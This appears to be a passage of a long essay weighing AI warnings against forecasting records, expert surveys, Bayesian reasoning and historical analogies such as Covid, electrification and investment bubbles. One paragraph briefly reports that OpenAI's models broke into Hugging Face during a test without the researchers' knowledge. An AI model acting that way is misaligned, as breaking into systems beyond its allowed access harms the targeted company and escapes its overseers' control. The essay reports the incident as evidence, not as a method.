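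So far, a good record of predicting next year's scores hasn't shown who is right about the longer run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had come due and their beliefs about human extinction. The typical participant also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

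The best available record of longer-running public predictions is graded by the forecasters themselves. State of AI Report's *Predictions* gives the forecasts in its annual review of the field 57% overall. They scored 75% on company actions, 63% on research, and only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Knowing a technology well evidently helps less with predicting governments and deals.

Insiders can also be right to expect failure. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve coauthors estimated in mid-2026 how likely an agent was to produce a paper good enough to satisfy the researchers whose question it was answering. Seven put the odds at 30% or less, and one put them at 95%. Most expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgment. The researchers rejected both of the agent's papers. Two papers are too few to score anyone's estimate, but the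 majority was not too cautious about this open-ended task, which had no answer key.

### The same question, 56 years apart

Many warnings rest on surveys of researchers rather than on scored forecasts. In the 2016 survey that Yudkowsky criticised, which Grace and colleagues published in 2017, respondents gave a much later date for when machines could do every *occupation* than for when they could do every *task*. AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times with nearly identical questions, including in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the gap has persisted.

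| Survey | Researchers | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that they can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the last column should never show a later date than the column before it. The latest survey doesn't establish why it does. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the task dates have been reported far more widely than the occupation dates. People who learn about expert opinion from the news have therefore mostly heard the earlier dates.

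The task date has moved earlier in every round, by 19 years in total. If researchers fully accounted for the evidence each time, their next revision would be about as likely to be later as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that they are learning too slowly, although each round questioned a different group. The latest date falls within the range of 2040 to 2050 that *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported from a much smaller poll more than ten years earlier.

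In September 2026, AI Impacts published the 2024 round of its survey of AI researchers as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were from December 2024, nearly two years earlier. AI Impacts had sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received answers from about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026, in Hungarian). The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

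Researchers' answers about danger depend less on wording than their forecast dates do. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction or a similar outcome in four ways and got a median of 5% from three of them and 10% from the other, according to its *FAQ*. This consistency shows that the researchers weren't just reacting to one badly written question, though nobody can check whether their estimates are accurate. However, Portfolio mentions a different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. These results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction is possible and still worry more about something else.

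Expert estimates of when AGI will arrive are hard to interpret without the definition used, as a more recent but much smaller poll shows. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it in 2050, if it comes this century. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The institute defined it as one that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every job that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost.

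### Who gains by warning?

People who sell AI have a reason to say it will soon be very powerful, because this attracts customers and investors. They might even gain by calling it dangerous. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that some sceptics argue that talk of doomsday could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors.

If the heads of AI companies say what they do to increase sales, their forecasts should be more dramatic than those of people with nothing to sell. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts did fall far short of what those leaders were predicting. But the same gap would appear if the leaders were honest and had seen more, so it can't show which explanation is true. Leaders motivated by sales should also avoid asking for anything that would reduce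 their sales. The waiting period that Amodei suggested for powerful new models would delay his own products, though it would delay his rivals' products too.

The sales motive can't explain the survey results, because few respondents work at leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, researchers at these companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, since their employers now publish less. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, and only nine of the experts came from frontier AI companies. However, its sample is biased in a different way, because nearly all the experts had spent at least two years working on AI risk, and people who think a risk is trivial seldom choose to work on it. Surveys of AI researchers in general may have a related bias, according to *Artificial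 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), because these researchers may be unusually optimistic about how far their field can go.

Some insiders have risked money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. NDTV reported that his shares had not yet vested. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, he accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

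If someone gives up money to warn about AI, that is good evidence that they mean it, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, but he was surely just as sincere in 2016, when he mistakenly said that people should stop training radiologists. Thousands of people work at AI companies, so a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small. Stronger evidence of danger would be an unusual number of resignations among people who have seen the same unreleased system.

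Sceptics also have reputations to protect. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how academics became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when earlier researchers' failed promises had given the whole field a bad name. A professor risks more embarrassment by predicting a revolution that doesn't come than by missing one that many colleagues also missed. If this motive affects what academics say, they should be bolder in a scored forecast than in conversation, which is roughly what Steinhardt noticed. The paper adds that AI researchers now struggle to name a concrete task that AI surely won't manage soon. Some even say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet they seem to live as before.

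Sceptics may have commercial interests too. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and told an interviewer that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI". He has also founded a company that is trying to build AI using a different method from his former rivals. Excluding everyone with such interests from the argument would leave almost nobody who knows the subject.

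### What one warning is worth

A motive matters because it changes how often somebody would give the same warning if the warning were false. Suppose that 1,000 technologies might each transform the economy within ten years, and that 50 of them will, a base rate of 5%. An expert warns about 40 of those 50 (80%) and 190 of the other 950 (20%). Of his 230 warnings, 40 are right, or 17%.

The general rule, which follows from Bayes's theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

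new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if it is true ÷ chance of the warning if it is false)

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The expert is four times as likely to warn when the change is coming as when it isn't, so his warning makes the odds 4 to 19. A second expert who is just as good and reaches his opinion independently makes them 16 to 19. If the second expert only repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 19, because he would have given the same warning whether or not the change was coming.

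| What an observer hears | Probability that the change is coming |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| The expert looks into it and doesn't warn | 1% |
| One warning | 17% |
| A second warning that copies the first | 17% |
| A second from someone who copies half the time and otherwise judges for himself | 24% |
| A second, independent warning | 46% |
| A third, independent warning | 77% |

The same calculation shows how motives affect the value of a warning. If a salesman would warn in 80% of cases whether or not the change was coming, his warning leaves the probability at 5%. Someone who would lose a great deal by warning might do so in only 40% of cases where the change is coming and 5% of cases where it isn't. His warning is eight times as likely when the change is coming, so it raises the probability to 30%. He fails to warn of more than half of the real changes, but his warnings deserve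 more attention than those of the expert who warns more freely.

Warnings about AI are rarely independent. In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Over the next two months Coxon resigned, a current head of a safety team at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, and Amodei called for a slowdown. The break-in was new evidence, and Bloomberg's article treats it as the start of a shift in public opinion. But if all three people spoke out partly because of it, an observer who treats each of them as a separate piece of evidence is counting the same break-in several times.

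Warnings based on different information are probably less likely to share the same error. An employee may have used an unreleased model, an outsider may have tested a released one, and an economist may have studied hiring. A thousand people who signed a letter after seeing METR's chart could all be wrong for the same reason. Discussion doesn't always make judgments less independent, however. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued about AI risk for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much.

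### Pearl Harbor and the Cassandras

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied warnings that failed. She distinguished "signals", clues that point to a particular danger, from "noise", the irrelevant or contradictory clues around them. Before the Japanese attack of December 1941, American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. In one, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which parts of the harbour. In hindsight this looks like a request for a list of targets, but the officers who read the message didn't think it singled out Hawaii, because Japan was also collecting reports on ships at Manila, at Panama and on the American west coast.

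They thought the message was almost as likely if Japan was going to attack somewhere else, so in the calculation above it hardly changed the odds. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had enough relevant materials but also "a plethora of irrelevant ones". After the attack, people remembered only the clues that fitted.

*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, tries to say in advance which warnings deserve attention. Clarke had warned the American government about al-Qaeda before September 2001. He and Eddy studied people whose correct predictions of disaster went unheeded, and called them Cassandras, after the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed. They look at four things:

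- the warning, which people tend to dismiss if nothing like it has happened before or if it sounds outlandish;
- the people who could act on it, who may each think it is somebody else's job;
- the person who gives it, who is typically a proven expert, argues from data, and feels personally responsible;
- the critics, who may have a professional stake in the old view or be too cautious to speak before the evidence is complete.

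They then applied this to people who were warning about future dangers, one of whom was Yudkowsky.

Their list is a useful guide to how people wrongly dismiss good warnings, but it is much less useful for telling good warnings from bad ones, because they drew it up from people who had turned out to be right. To judge whether a trait marks a good warning, we also need to know how common it is among experts who raised false alarms. Plenty of those experts also argued from data and felt personally responsible, and a warning that seems outlandish is usually wrong. Even a real Cassandra can be wrong later. The analyst Meredith Whitney, who is on their list of Cassandras, warned about American banks before the crisis of 2008. In December 2010 she predicted defaults on American municipal bonds worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and they never came.

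### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

A warning can be probably false and still be a good reason to do something. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if the danger is real. Without it, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability of the danger. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p > C / L

Suppose a worker can spend $1,000 on learning to use AI, which would save him $20,000 if his job changes as quickly as Shumer predicts. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of that change is above 5%, and one ordinary warning raises it to 17%. Over the 1,000 imaginary technologies, someone who acted on every warning would spend $230,000 and prevent losses of $800,000, even though the money would be wasted more than four times out of five.

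Suppose a student might give up a medical career because of the same warning. Doing so would cost her $500,000 whether or not the warning is true, and would save her $1 million if it is. Giving up the career makes financial sense only if the warning has a more than 50% chance of being true. Even two independent warnings would not quite raise the probability that high.

The rule leaves out the option of waiting. If the student can take a first year of courses that suit several careers, she can hear next year's warnings before she decides. Waiting is less useful when the danger doubles every few months, because the precaution may no longer work by the time a second warning comes.

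It also gives little guidance when the possible loss, L, is enormous, because the threshold falls towards zero and any warning seems to justify any precaution. People then have to argue about what the precaution costs and whether it would prevent anything. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the study of 272 experts, says in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that industries such as aviation would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks above that level if nobody takes further measures. But the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and one bad hurricane can cause a loss that large. A 10% chance of such a loss doesn't justify the same precautions as a 10% chance of extinction.

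Researchers who agree that the danger is considerable still disagree about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. When asked what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower, and 29% the present speed. More accurate risk estimates wouldn't be enough to settle this disagreement, because some researchers probably think that slowing down would have serious downsides or wouldn't make AI safer.

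The assumed base rate of 5% affects all these results more than any other figure. With a base rate of 1%, one warning from the same expert gives a probability of 4%, and the worker should keep his $1,000. With a base rate of 20%, it gives 50%, and the student's two options are about equally good. Nobody can measure the base rate for AI directly, so people have to estimate it from earlier technologies, and the estimate depends on which ones they count.

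## Which past episode is AI like?

Any base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past cases with which someone compares the new one. An official in February 2020 might have wanted to know how often an alarming outbreak becomes a worldwide disaster. The outbreaks that had alarmed experts since 2000 included SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika, none of which killed a million people. Adding the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, each of which killed at least a million, would have raised the rate from zero in five to three in eight. The longer list is also biased, because people remember the last century's pandemics better than its false alarms, such as the swine flu scare of 1976.

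Comparing AI with a single past case can be more informative than counting many cases, if the comparison rests on a shared cause. Factories took decades to get much out of electricity, largely because owners had to reorganise them first. If firms have to reorganise just as thoroughly before AI helps them much, its effects should be slow for the same reason. If they don't, electricity's slow start is no evidence about how quickly AI will have effects, even if the two technologies look similar in other ways.

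### Do comparisons make good forecasts?

Experts who forecast by comparison do better when they follow a procedure, though still not very well. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, had experts predict what people would decide in eight conflicts. Experts who used no particular method were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who followed the procedure listed similar past cases, rated how close each was to the new conflict, and matched each case's outcome to one of the new conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator could then derive a forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, or 60% for experts who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration between experts didn't improve accuracy.

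The 60% may partly reflect the experts' experience, which might have helped them forecast well by any method. Choosing between a few possible decisions is also easier than naming the year a technology will spread. But whatever the subject, having to rate the similarities first makes it harder for an expert to pick whichever case gives the answer they wanted.

Political leaders seldom work this way. In 1965 President Johnson's advisers argued about whether to send large forces to Vietnam. According to a Rockefeller Foundation article on how people describe AI, this was ultimately a dispute between historical comparisons. Some advisers thought of Munich in 1938, where Britain and France had given way to Hitler. Others thought of Korea, where American troops had saved the south. George Ball, who opposed escalation, thought of the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. The political scientist Yuen Foong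 Khong studied these arguments in *Analogies at War* (1992) and found that leaders tended to take the first comparison that came to mind, usually one with surface similarities, and to keep it when others pointed out the differences. Covid-19 comes to mind just as easily for anyone writing in 2026, because every adult reader remembers it.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 comparisons for AI and describes what each draws attention to. Comparing AI to electricity leads people to think about how widely they can use it and who gains, while comparing it to nuclear weapons leads them to think about races between states. Maas doesn't call any comparison wrong, but he warns that choosing one hides the others, and that a comparison can leave out an important feature of AI or add one that it lacks.

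A comparison may sway opinion only modestly. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people recommended tougher law enforcement more often when crime was described as a "beast" rather than a "virus", but most people chose law enforcement in both cases. Making Science Public (2025) reports that research on AI metaphors has since grown to dozens of papers, and that the metaphors shifted in little more than a year. Most of the comparisons in Maas's list concern what AI is or how to regulate it. Few help forecast when something will happen, because that requires a past case with dates.

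### January to March 2020

The dates of events in the Covid pandemic are very well documented. Medical Xpress (2021) and Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) describe the first steps the World Health Organization (WHO) took, and Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) collects examples of how journalists and forecasters interpreted the news.

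| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's office in China notices a report of "viral pneumonia" in Wuhan |
| First half of January | Some sophisticated investors seem to start taking the virus into account |
| 20 and 21 January | China, then WHO, confirms that the virus passes between people |
| 22 January | WHO's emergency committee stops short of declaring an international emergency |
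| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | WHO declares the emergency |
| 6 February | China has reported 24,324 cases, 3,887 of them new that day |
| 12 February | The Dow Jones index of American shares reaches a record |
| 20 February | Superforecasters see a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later |
| 24 to 28 February | American shares lose more than a tenth of their value |
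| 11 March | WHO first uses the word "pandemic" |
| 20 March | WHO's count of cases is above 200,000 |

Some investors noticed the virus very early, but *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) finds that analysts, managers and most investors began to pay attention only after 20 January. The 13 March version reports that American firms that relied on Chinese supplies or exported heavily to China suffered more than others in the same industry. Investors seem to have noticed the virus but expected a Chinese problem that would disrupt American trade, and share prices in general kept rising until the middle of February.

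The Chinese figures of 6 February already implied rapid growth. The 3,887 new cases had raised the total from 20,437 by 19% in a day, and at that rate it would double in four days. Then growth in China slowed under the lockdown. By 20 February there were about 75,000 cases worldwide, only about 1,000 of them outside China. The superforecasters' 3% was a poor forecast in hindsight, but they had a reason for it, because nearly all known cases were in a country where the outbreak was levelling off.

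Two weeks later, the forecasters still saw no reason to revise their forecast, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, and that is harder to defend. By 5 March there were about 15,000 cases outside China, after nearly four doublings in a fortnight. Another fifteen days at that pace would bring the number above 200,000. The worldwide total had risen by only a quarter because China's large count was almost constant, which hid the growth everywhere else.

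Experts underestimated the virus even when its growth was obvious. In mid-March, 18 American infectious disease experts predicted how many confirmed cases the country would have by late that month. Their average prediction was 20,000, and the actual count was 122,653, about six times as high. American cases were then doubling about every three days, so the error was equivalent to about a week of growth.

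Many journalists dismissed the risk of a pandemic. Vox tweeted "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." A week later it published an article by Kelsey Piper, who thought a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but said it was too soon to tell people they had nothing to worry about. She then wrote another urging readers to buy essential supplies. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, argues that people like her predicted the pandemic no better than others did, but acted on a 10% chance of disaster instead of waiting for proof. However, he doesn't know what probabilities most of them had in mind, and he chose his examples after he knew the outcome.

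One of his examples also helps explain why other people hesitated. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in February 2020 that preparing for the virus was a civic duty. In 2014 she had given much the same warning about Ebola, quoting an official American projection of a million cases by the end of the year, when there turned out to be about 30,000. Alexander defends the Ebola warning because alarm may have helped contain the disease and because she had said only that disaster was possible. Still, readers who remembered that warning had some reason to discount the one in 2020.

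The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) is harsher than Alexander about that winter. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes its conclusion that the need for a full-scale response was clear by the end of January and that February was "a lost month". According to MEAWW's *How did China and WHO fail to control Covid-19?*, the panel also asked whether it would have helped for WHO to use the word "pandemic" before 11 March. Alexander thinks it was very hard in mid-February to predict how bad things would get, though he credits a few people who did. Both can be right, because governments could have had good reason to prepare while the disaster was still unlikely.

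### What AI shares with an epidemic

In early 2020, people were slow to notice the growth of COVID-19 partly because case numbers were still small, and they can miss growth in AI's capabilities for the same reason. People also fear looking foolish in both cases. Those who stocked up in February 2020 risked the kind of mockery that Alexander documents, and a manager who reorganises her department around AI takes a similar risk.

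Shumer claims more than this when he writes that AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid". Covid went through such a phase, but so did the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which turned out to be less serious than the loudest warnings predicted. If people dismiss false alarms about as often as real ones, their dismissal isn't evidence either way. The history of a virus also doesn't indicate how big AI's effects will be.

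The way Covid-19 spread has no close equivalent in AI. By the end of January 2020, epidemiologists estimated that each infected person infected two or three others within about a week. At that rate, cases would grow fast as long as people kept meeting. Nobody has found a similar rate at which one firm's use of AI leads other firms to adopt it. People also caught the virus without choosing to, whereas a firm has to decide to use AI, pay for it, and often get a lawyer's approval.

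Pavón makes a similar point when he calls Covid "fast, biological, and indifferent to human institutions" and contrasts it with AI, which has to pass through procurement, regulation and liability rules. He overstates the contrast, because the Wuhan lockdown slowed the virus considerably. He also writes that nobody needed a 5,000-word essay to be convinced that Covid was real, but in February 2020 many people did need convincing, and Piper and Tufekci were writing to persuade them.

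Covid-19 also spread much faster than AI is improving. Outside China, cases doubled about seven times between 20 February and 20 March 2020. If AI's task horizon doubles every four months, seven doublings take more than two years, and someone who ignores AI for a month misses a quarter of one doubling. The month lost in 2020 is therefore a poor argument for urgency about AI, unless a particular decision has its own deadline.

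John Coogan, who presents a daily technology show, answered Shumer's essay in *AI Is Not Covid* the day after it appeared. He agrees that many people judge AI by outdated models and should hear about the new ones. He dislikes the comparison with Covid partly because infections followed a logistic curve and had to stop growing when the virus ran out of people to infect. This is true, but it would have been a bad reason for calm in February 2020. There were then about 1,000 cases outside China, and they could have doubled more than twenty times before reaching the world's population of nearly eight billion.

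His other objections are better. He expects society to change in a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust, and he points out that AI won't affect everyone equally. Anyone could catch Covid, so it made sense to warn everybody. But patients of his friend, a surgeon, still want him to operate, and parents aren't ready to have a robot teach their children. He doesn't think people whose jobs are far from software needed to change course in February 2026.

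A reader replied that AI is "reverse COVID", as though the virus infected people through their computer screens. In this version, office workers are in the most danger, and people who work with their hands or face to face are in the least. The reader accepts that exposure is uneven, but the reply shows how much Coogan's argument depends on his choice of friends. It would have been harder to make about a translator or a paralegal. Shumer could also answer Coogan's point about bottlenecks, since he allows that AI's effects will take some time to work through the economy. But the COVID comparison then applies only to how people react to a warning, not to how fast their lives will change.

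### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform manufacturing. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the delay to how factories used power. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected these to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

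At first owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. From the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but energy was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs.

The larger benefits came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes, and put up lighter buildings, because the roof no longer had to support heavy shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. By 1904 most observers expected separate motors to replace shafts for nearly all large tools. But some engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and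 one shoe factory in Maine used electric motors to turn its shafts until 1962.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machines, United States |
|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% |
| 1899 | just under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| around 1919 | about 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

The productivity gains came later still. According to the figures Devine uses, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 28% between 1899 and 1919, then by 72% in the next ten years. The economist Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. He joked that observers in 1900 could have found dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, warned that the parallel had many limitations if taken too literally. Still, the parallel held up quite well, as American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s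 and stayed high for about a decade. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* now applies the same history to AI.

The need to rebuild factories was only one cause of the delay. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that manufacturers who adopted electricity raised their productivity and output compared with those who didn't. Average wages rose, although skilled workers gained more and labour's share of income fell. Despite these gains, adoption was slow, and the study points to power transmission and finance as reasons. A mill owner needed either a connection to a power line or his own generator, and he might have had to borrow for either.

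Only some of these causes apply to AI. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but changes none of its procedures resembles a factory that bought an electric motor but kept the shafts, and reorganising its work may also take years. But a firm that already has computers can start with a monthly subscription, without a new power line or building. AI may also be able to help managers reorganise the work, which electric motors couldn't do. The comparison is therefore better evidence that there will be a delay between adopting AI and benefiting from it than that the delay will last as many decades as it did with electricity.

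Adoption figures can also mislead when they measure different things. Electric motors reached 25% of factory power about 26 years after their first factory use. Less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, 22% of American firms said they used AI. These figures make AI seem far ahead, but Devine's measure the share of driving power that was electric, while the survey counts any firm that uses AI at all. The closest equivalent to Devine's measure is the share of working hours in which people use AI, which the estimate from 2024 put at 0.5% to 3.5%. By that measure, AI was then about where factory electricity had been in the 1890s.

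### Railways and the dot-com boom

People who call AI a bubble usually have railways or the internet in mind. In Britain, railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Meanwhile the network grew from about 2,000 miles to more than 6,000. Many lines cost more and earned less than their promoters had promised, partly because companies built competing routes. Many shareholders never got their money back, although the railways they had funded stayed in use.

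The dot-com boom ended in much the same way. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. Over those fifteen years, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half to more than four-fifths. Someone who said in 1999 that the internet would change daily life and that internet shares were far too expensive would have been right about both.

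Some of the losses came from a mistake about how fast internet traffic was growing. In the late 1990s, telecoms executives and American officials said it was doubling every 100 days. It had grown about that fast briefly in the mid-1990s, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that it was doubling roughly once a year. Over two years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 160 and the second by four. Companies that had laid enough cable for the first rate had far more than they could sell.

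The railway and internet booms also make bubbles look more productive than they are, because people remember them for what they left behind. A fair count has to include technologies that did not survive their booms, such as plank roads. From the late 1840s, American investors financed thousands of miles of these wooden toll roads. Promoters expected the planks to last at least eight years, but they often rotted after four or five, and companies soon abandoned most of the roads.

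In both successful booms, investors paid for growth before anyone knew which companies would profit, and competition then passed much of the benefit to customers. This could easily happen with AI, since several companies sell similar models. But a crash might damage AI more than it damaged railways, because embankments and buried cables stay useful for decades after their owners go bankrupt, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. Developers also depend on investors to pay for ever larger training runs, so a crash could slow the technology itself.

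Share prices are therefore an unreliable guide to whether AI works. Shumer says software companies lost $1 trillion in market value in one week of February 2026 because the market was "spooked". On his reading, investors sold because they feared AI would succeed. If the shares of AI developers fell, the technology might have disappointed, or it might only have become cheap.

### When will half of American firms use AI?

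The forecast of when half of American firms will use AI depends heavily on the choice of comparison. According to the Census Bureau, 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach half in early 2031. It will reach half sooner if it keeps growing by the same percentage, a factor of 1.22 every eight months.

A logistic curve lies between the two. With a ceiling of 100%, the odds of use (users divided by non-users) grow by a constant factor each period. They rose from 18/82 to 22/78 in eight months, a factor of about 1.28. At that rate, they would reach 1, meaning half of all firms are users, after about five more eight-month periods.

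| How adoption continues from 22% | July 2027 | July 2028 | Half of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | 30% | 40% | spring 2029 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | 29% | 37% | late 2029 |
| Straight line | 28% | 34% | early 2031 |
| The pace of electric power in factories after it reached 22% | 24% | 26% | about 2038 |

Firms have taken up AI too slowly for the fastest comparisons to fit. If the odds of a firm using AI had doubled every four days, as Covid-19 cases did outside China in early 2020, half of firms would have been using it within nine days of the November survey. If the odds had doubled every four months, roughly the recent pace of AI's task horizon, the share would have been 47% by July. Internet use among American adults is a more plausible guide. It rose from about a fifth in 1996 to about half in 2000, and at the same pace, half of firms would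 be using AI in 2030.

AI adoption would have to slow sharply to match the electricity row. The share of firms using AI rose four percentage points in eight months, while electric motors' share of power rose two points a year between 1899 and 1909. The row is also a rough guide to the low end, because it is based on growth in a share of power, not a share of firms.

Electrification also offers a test of the first three methods, because in 1909 it was about as far along as firms' use of AI was in 2026. Projected from only its 1899 and 1909 shares, electricity would have reached half of factory power in 1913 with constant percentage growth, in 1915 with a logistic curve, and in 1921 with a straight line. It actually reached half around 1919. The straight line came closest and was the only method that gave too late a date. One case can't show which method is best, but this one is a reason to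 treat 2029 as an early estimate and to expect 2030 or 2031 instead.

Small errors in the survey change the projected dates a good deal. If 18% and 22% are rounded figures, the true rise could be anywhere from about three to about five points, and the straight-line projection could reach half of firms as early as spring 2030 or as late as the end of 2032. The logistic projection also depends on how many firms ever have a use for AI. If only 60% do, it reaches half of firms in spring 2031 instead of late 2029, and if only 45% do, it never reaches half. A plumber with two employees, for example, may never need AI, or may start using it without noticing when his accounting software adds it.

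### What to ask of a comparison

Readers can start to judge a comparison between AI and a past episode by asking what drove the earlier growth. Covid infections grew because infected people met others, while factories electrified because owners expected to make more goods at lower cost. A firm that adopts AI after seeing a competitor save money is behaving like those factory owners, so electrification is a better guide to AI adoption than the better-known example of Covid.

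A good comparison also needs to have had similar room to grow. Solar power kept growing for decades partly because it began as a tiny share of the world's electricity. Firms' use of AI has less room left, since a share of 22% can double only twice before it nears 100%. AI's capabilities may have much further to go, so a past case that fits either adoption or capabilities can mislead about the other.

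Several cases are better than one, especially if the forecaster chooses them before looking at how they ended. A forecaster who picks only flight and nuclear fission has picked two technologies that worked. Adding fusion power, plank roads and the Ebola warning of 2014 would give a fairer picture of what happens after people become excited or alarmed.

Finally, a comparison should come with a result that would prove it wrong. The share of firms using AI could provide one, but July 2027 will be too early to tell, because the first three rows of the table are only two percentage points apart then. A share below 30% in July 2028 would count against all three rows and in favour of the slower electrical timetable. A share above 45% would mean that adoption had sped up and that neither electricity nor the recent trend was a good guide.

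Shumer's comparison has no such test, because however long people went on finding AI overblown, he could say that they hadn't woken up yet. But his own account suggests one. He says the world changed over about three weeks in 2020, long enough for about five doublings at that spring's pace. At four months per doubling, five doublings from February 2026 end in October 2027. If AI hasn't changed most people's lives by then, the comparison will have failed even after allowing for AI's slower pace.

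## Once people notice, do they act?

Noticing a fast-growing technology early is useful only if people then act. There are four steps from the first news to an effective response. People hear of the technology (attention), come to think it matters a lot (belief), say so publicly (public statement), and finally give something up or pass a law with penalties (action). Each step can happen without the next. Lammers and colleagues, for example, raised people's support for social distancing but didn't check whether they kept their distance.

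### What Americans think of AI

Almost all American adults have noticed AI. In June 2025, 95% had heard at least a little about it, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of a Pew Research Center report. Pew has also asked since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives the whole series of results.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally both |
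|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July and August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks before the second survey, and the release hardly changed the answers. Concern rose by 14 points over the next eight months. Pew didn't ask in between, so its figures can't show whether one event or several caused the rise.

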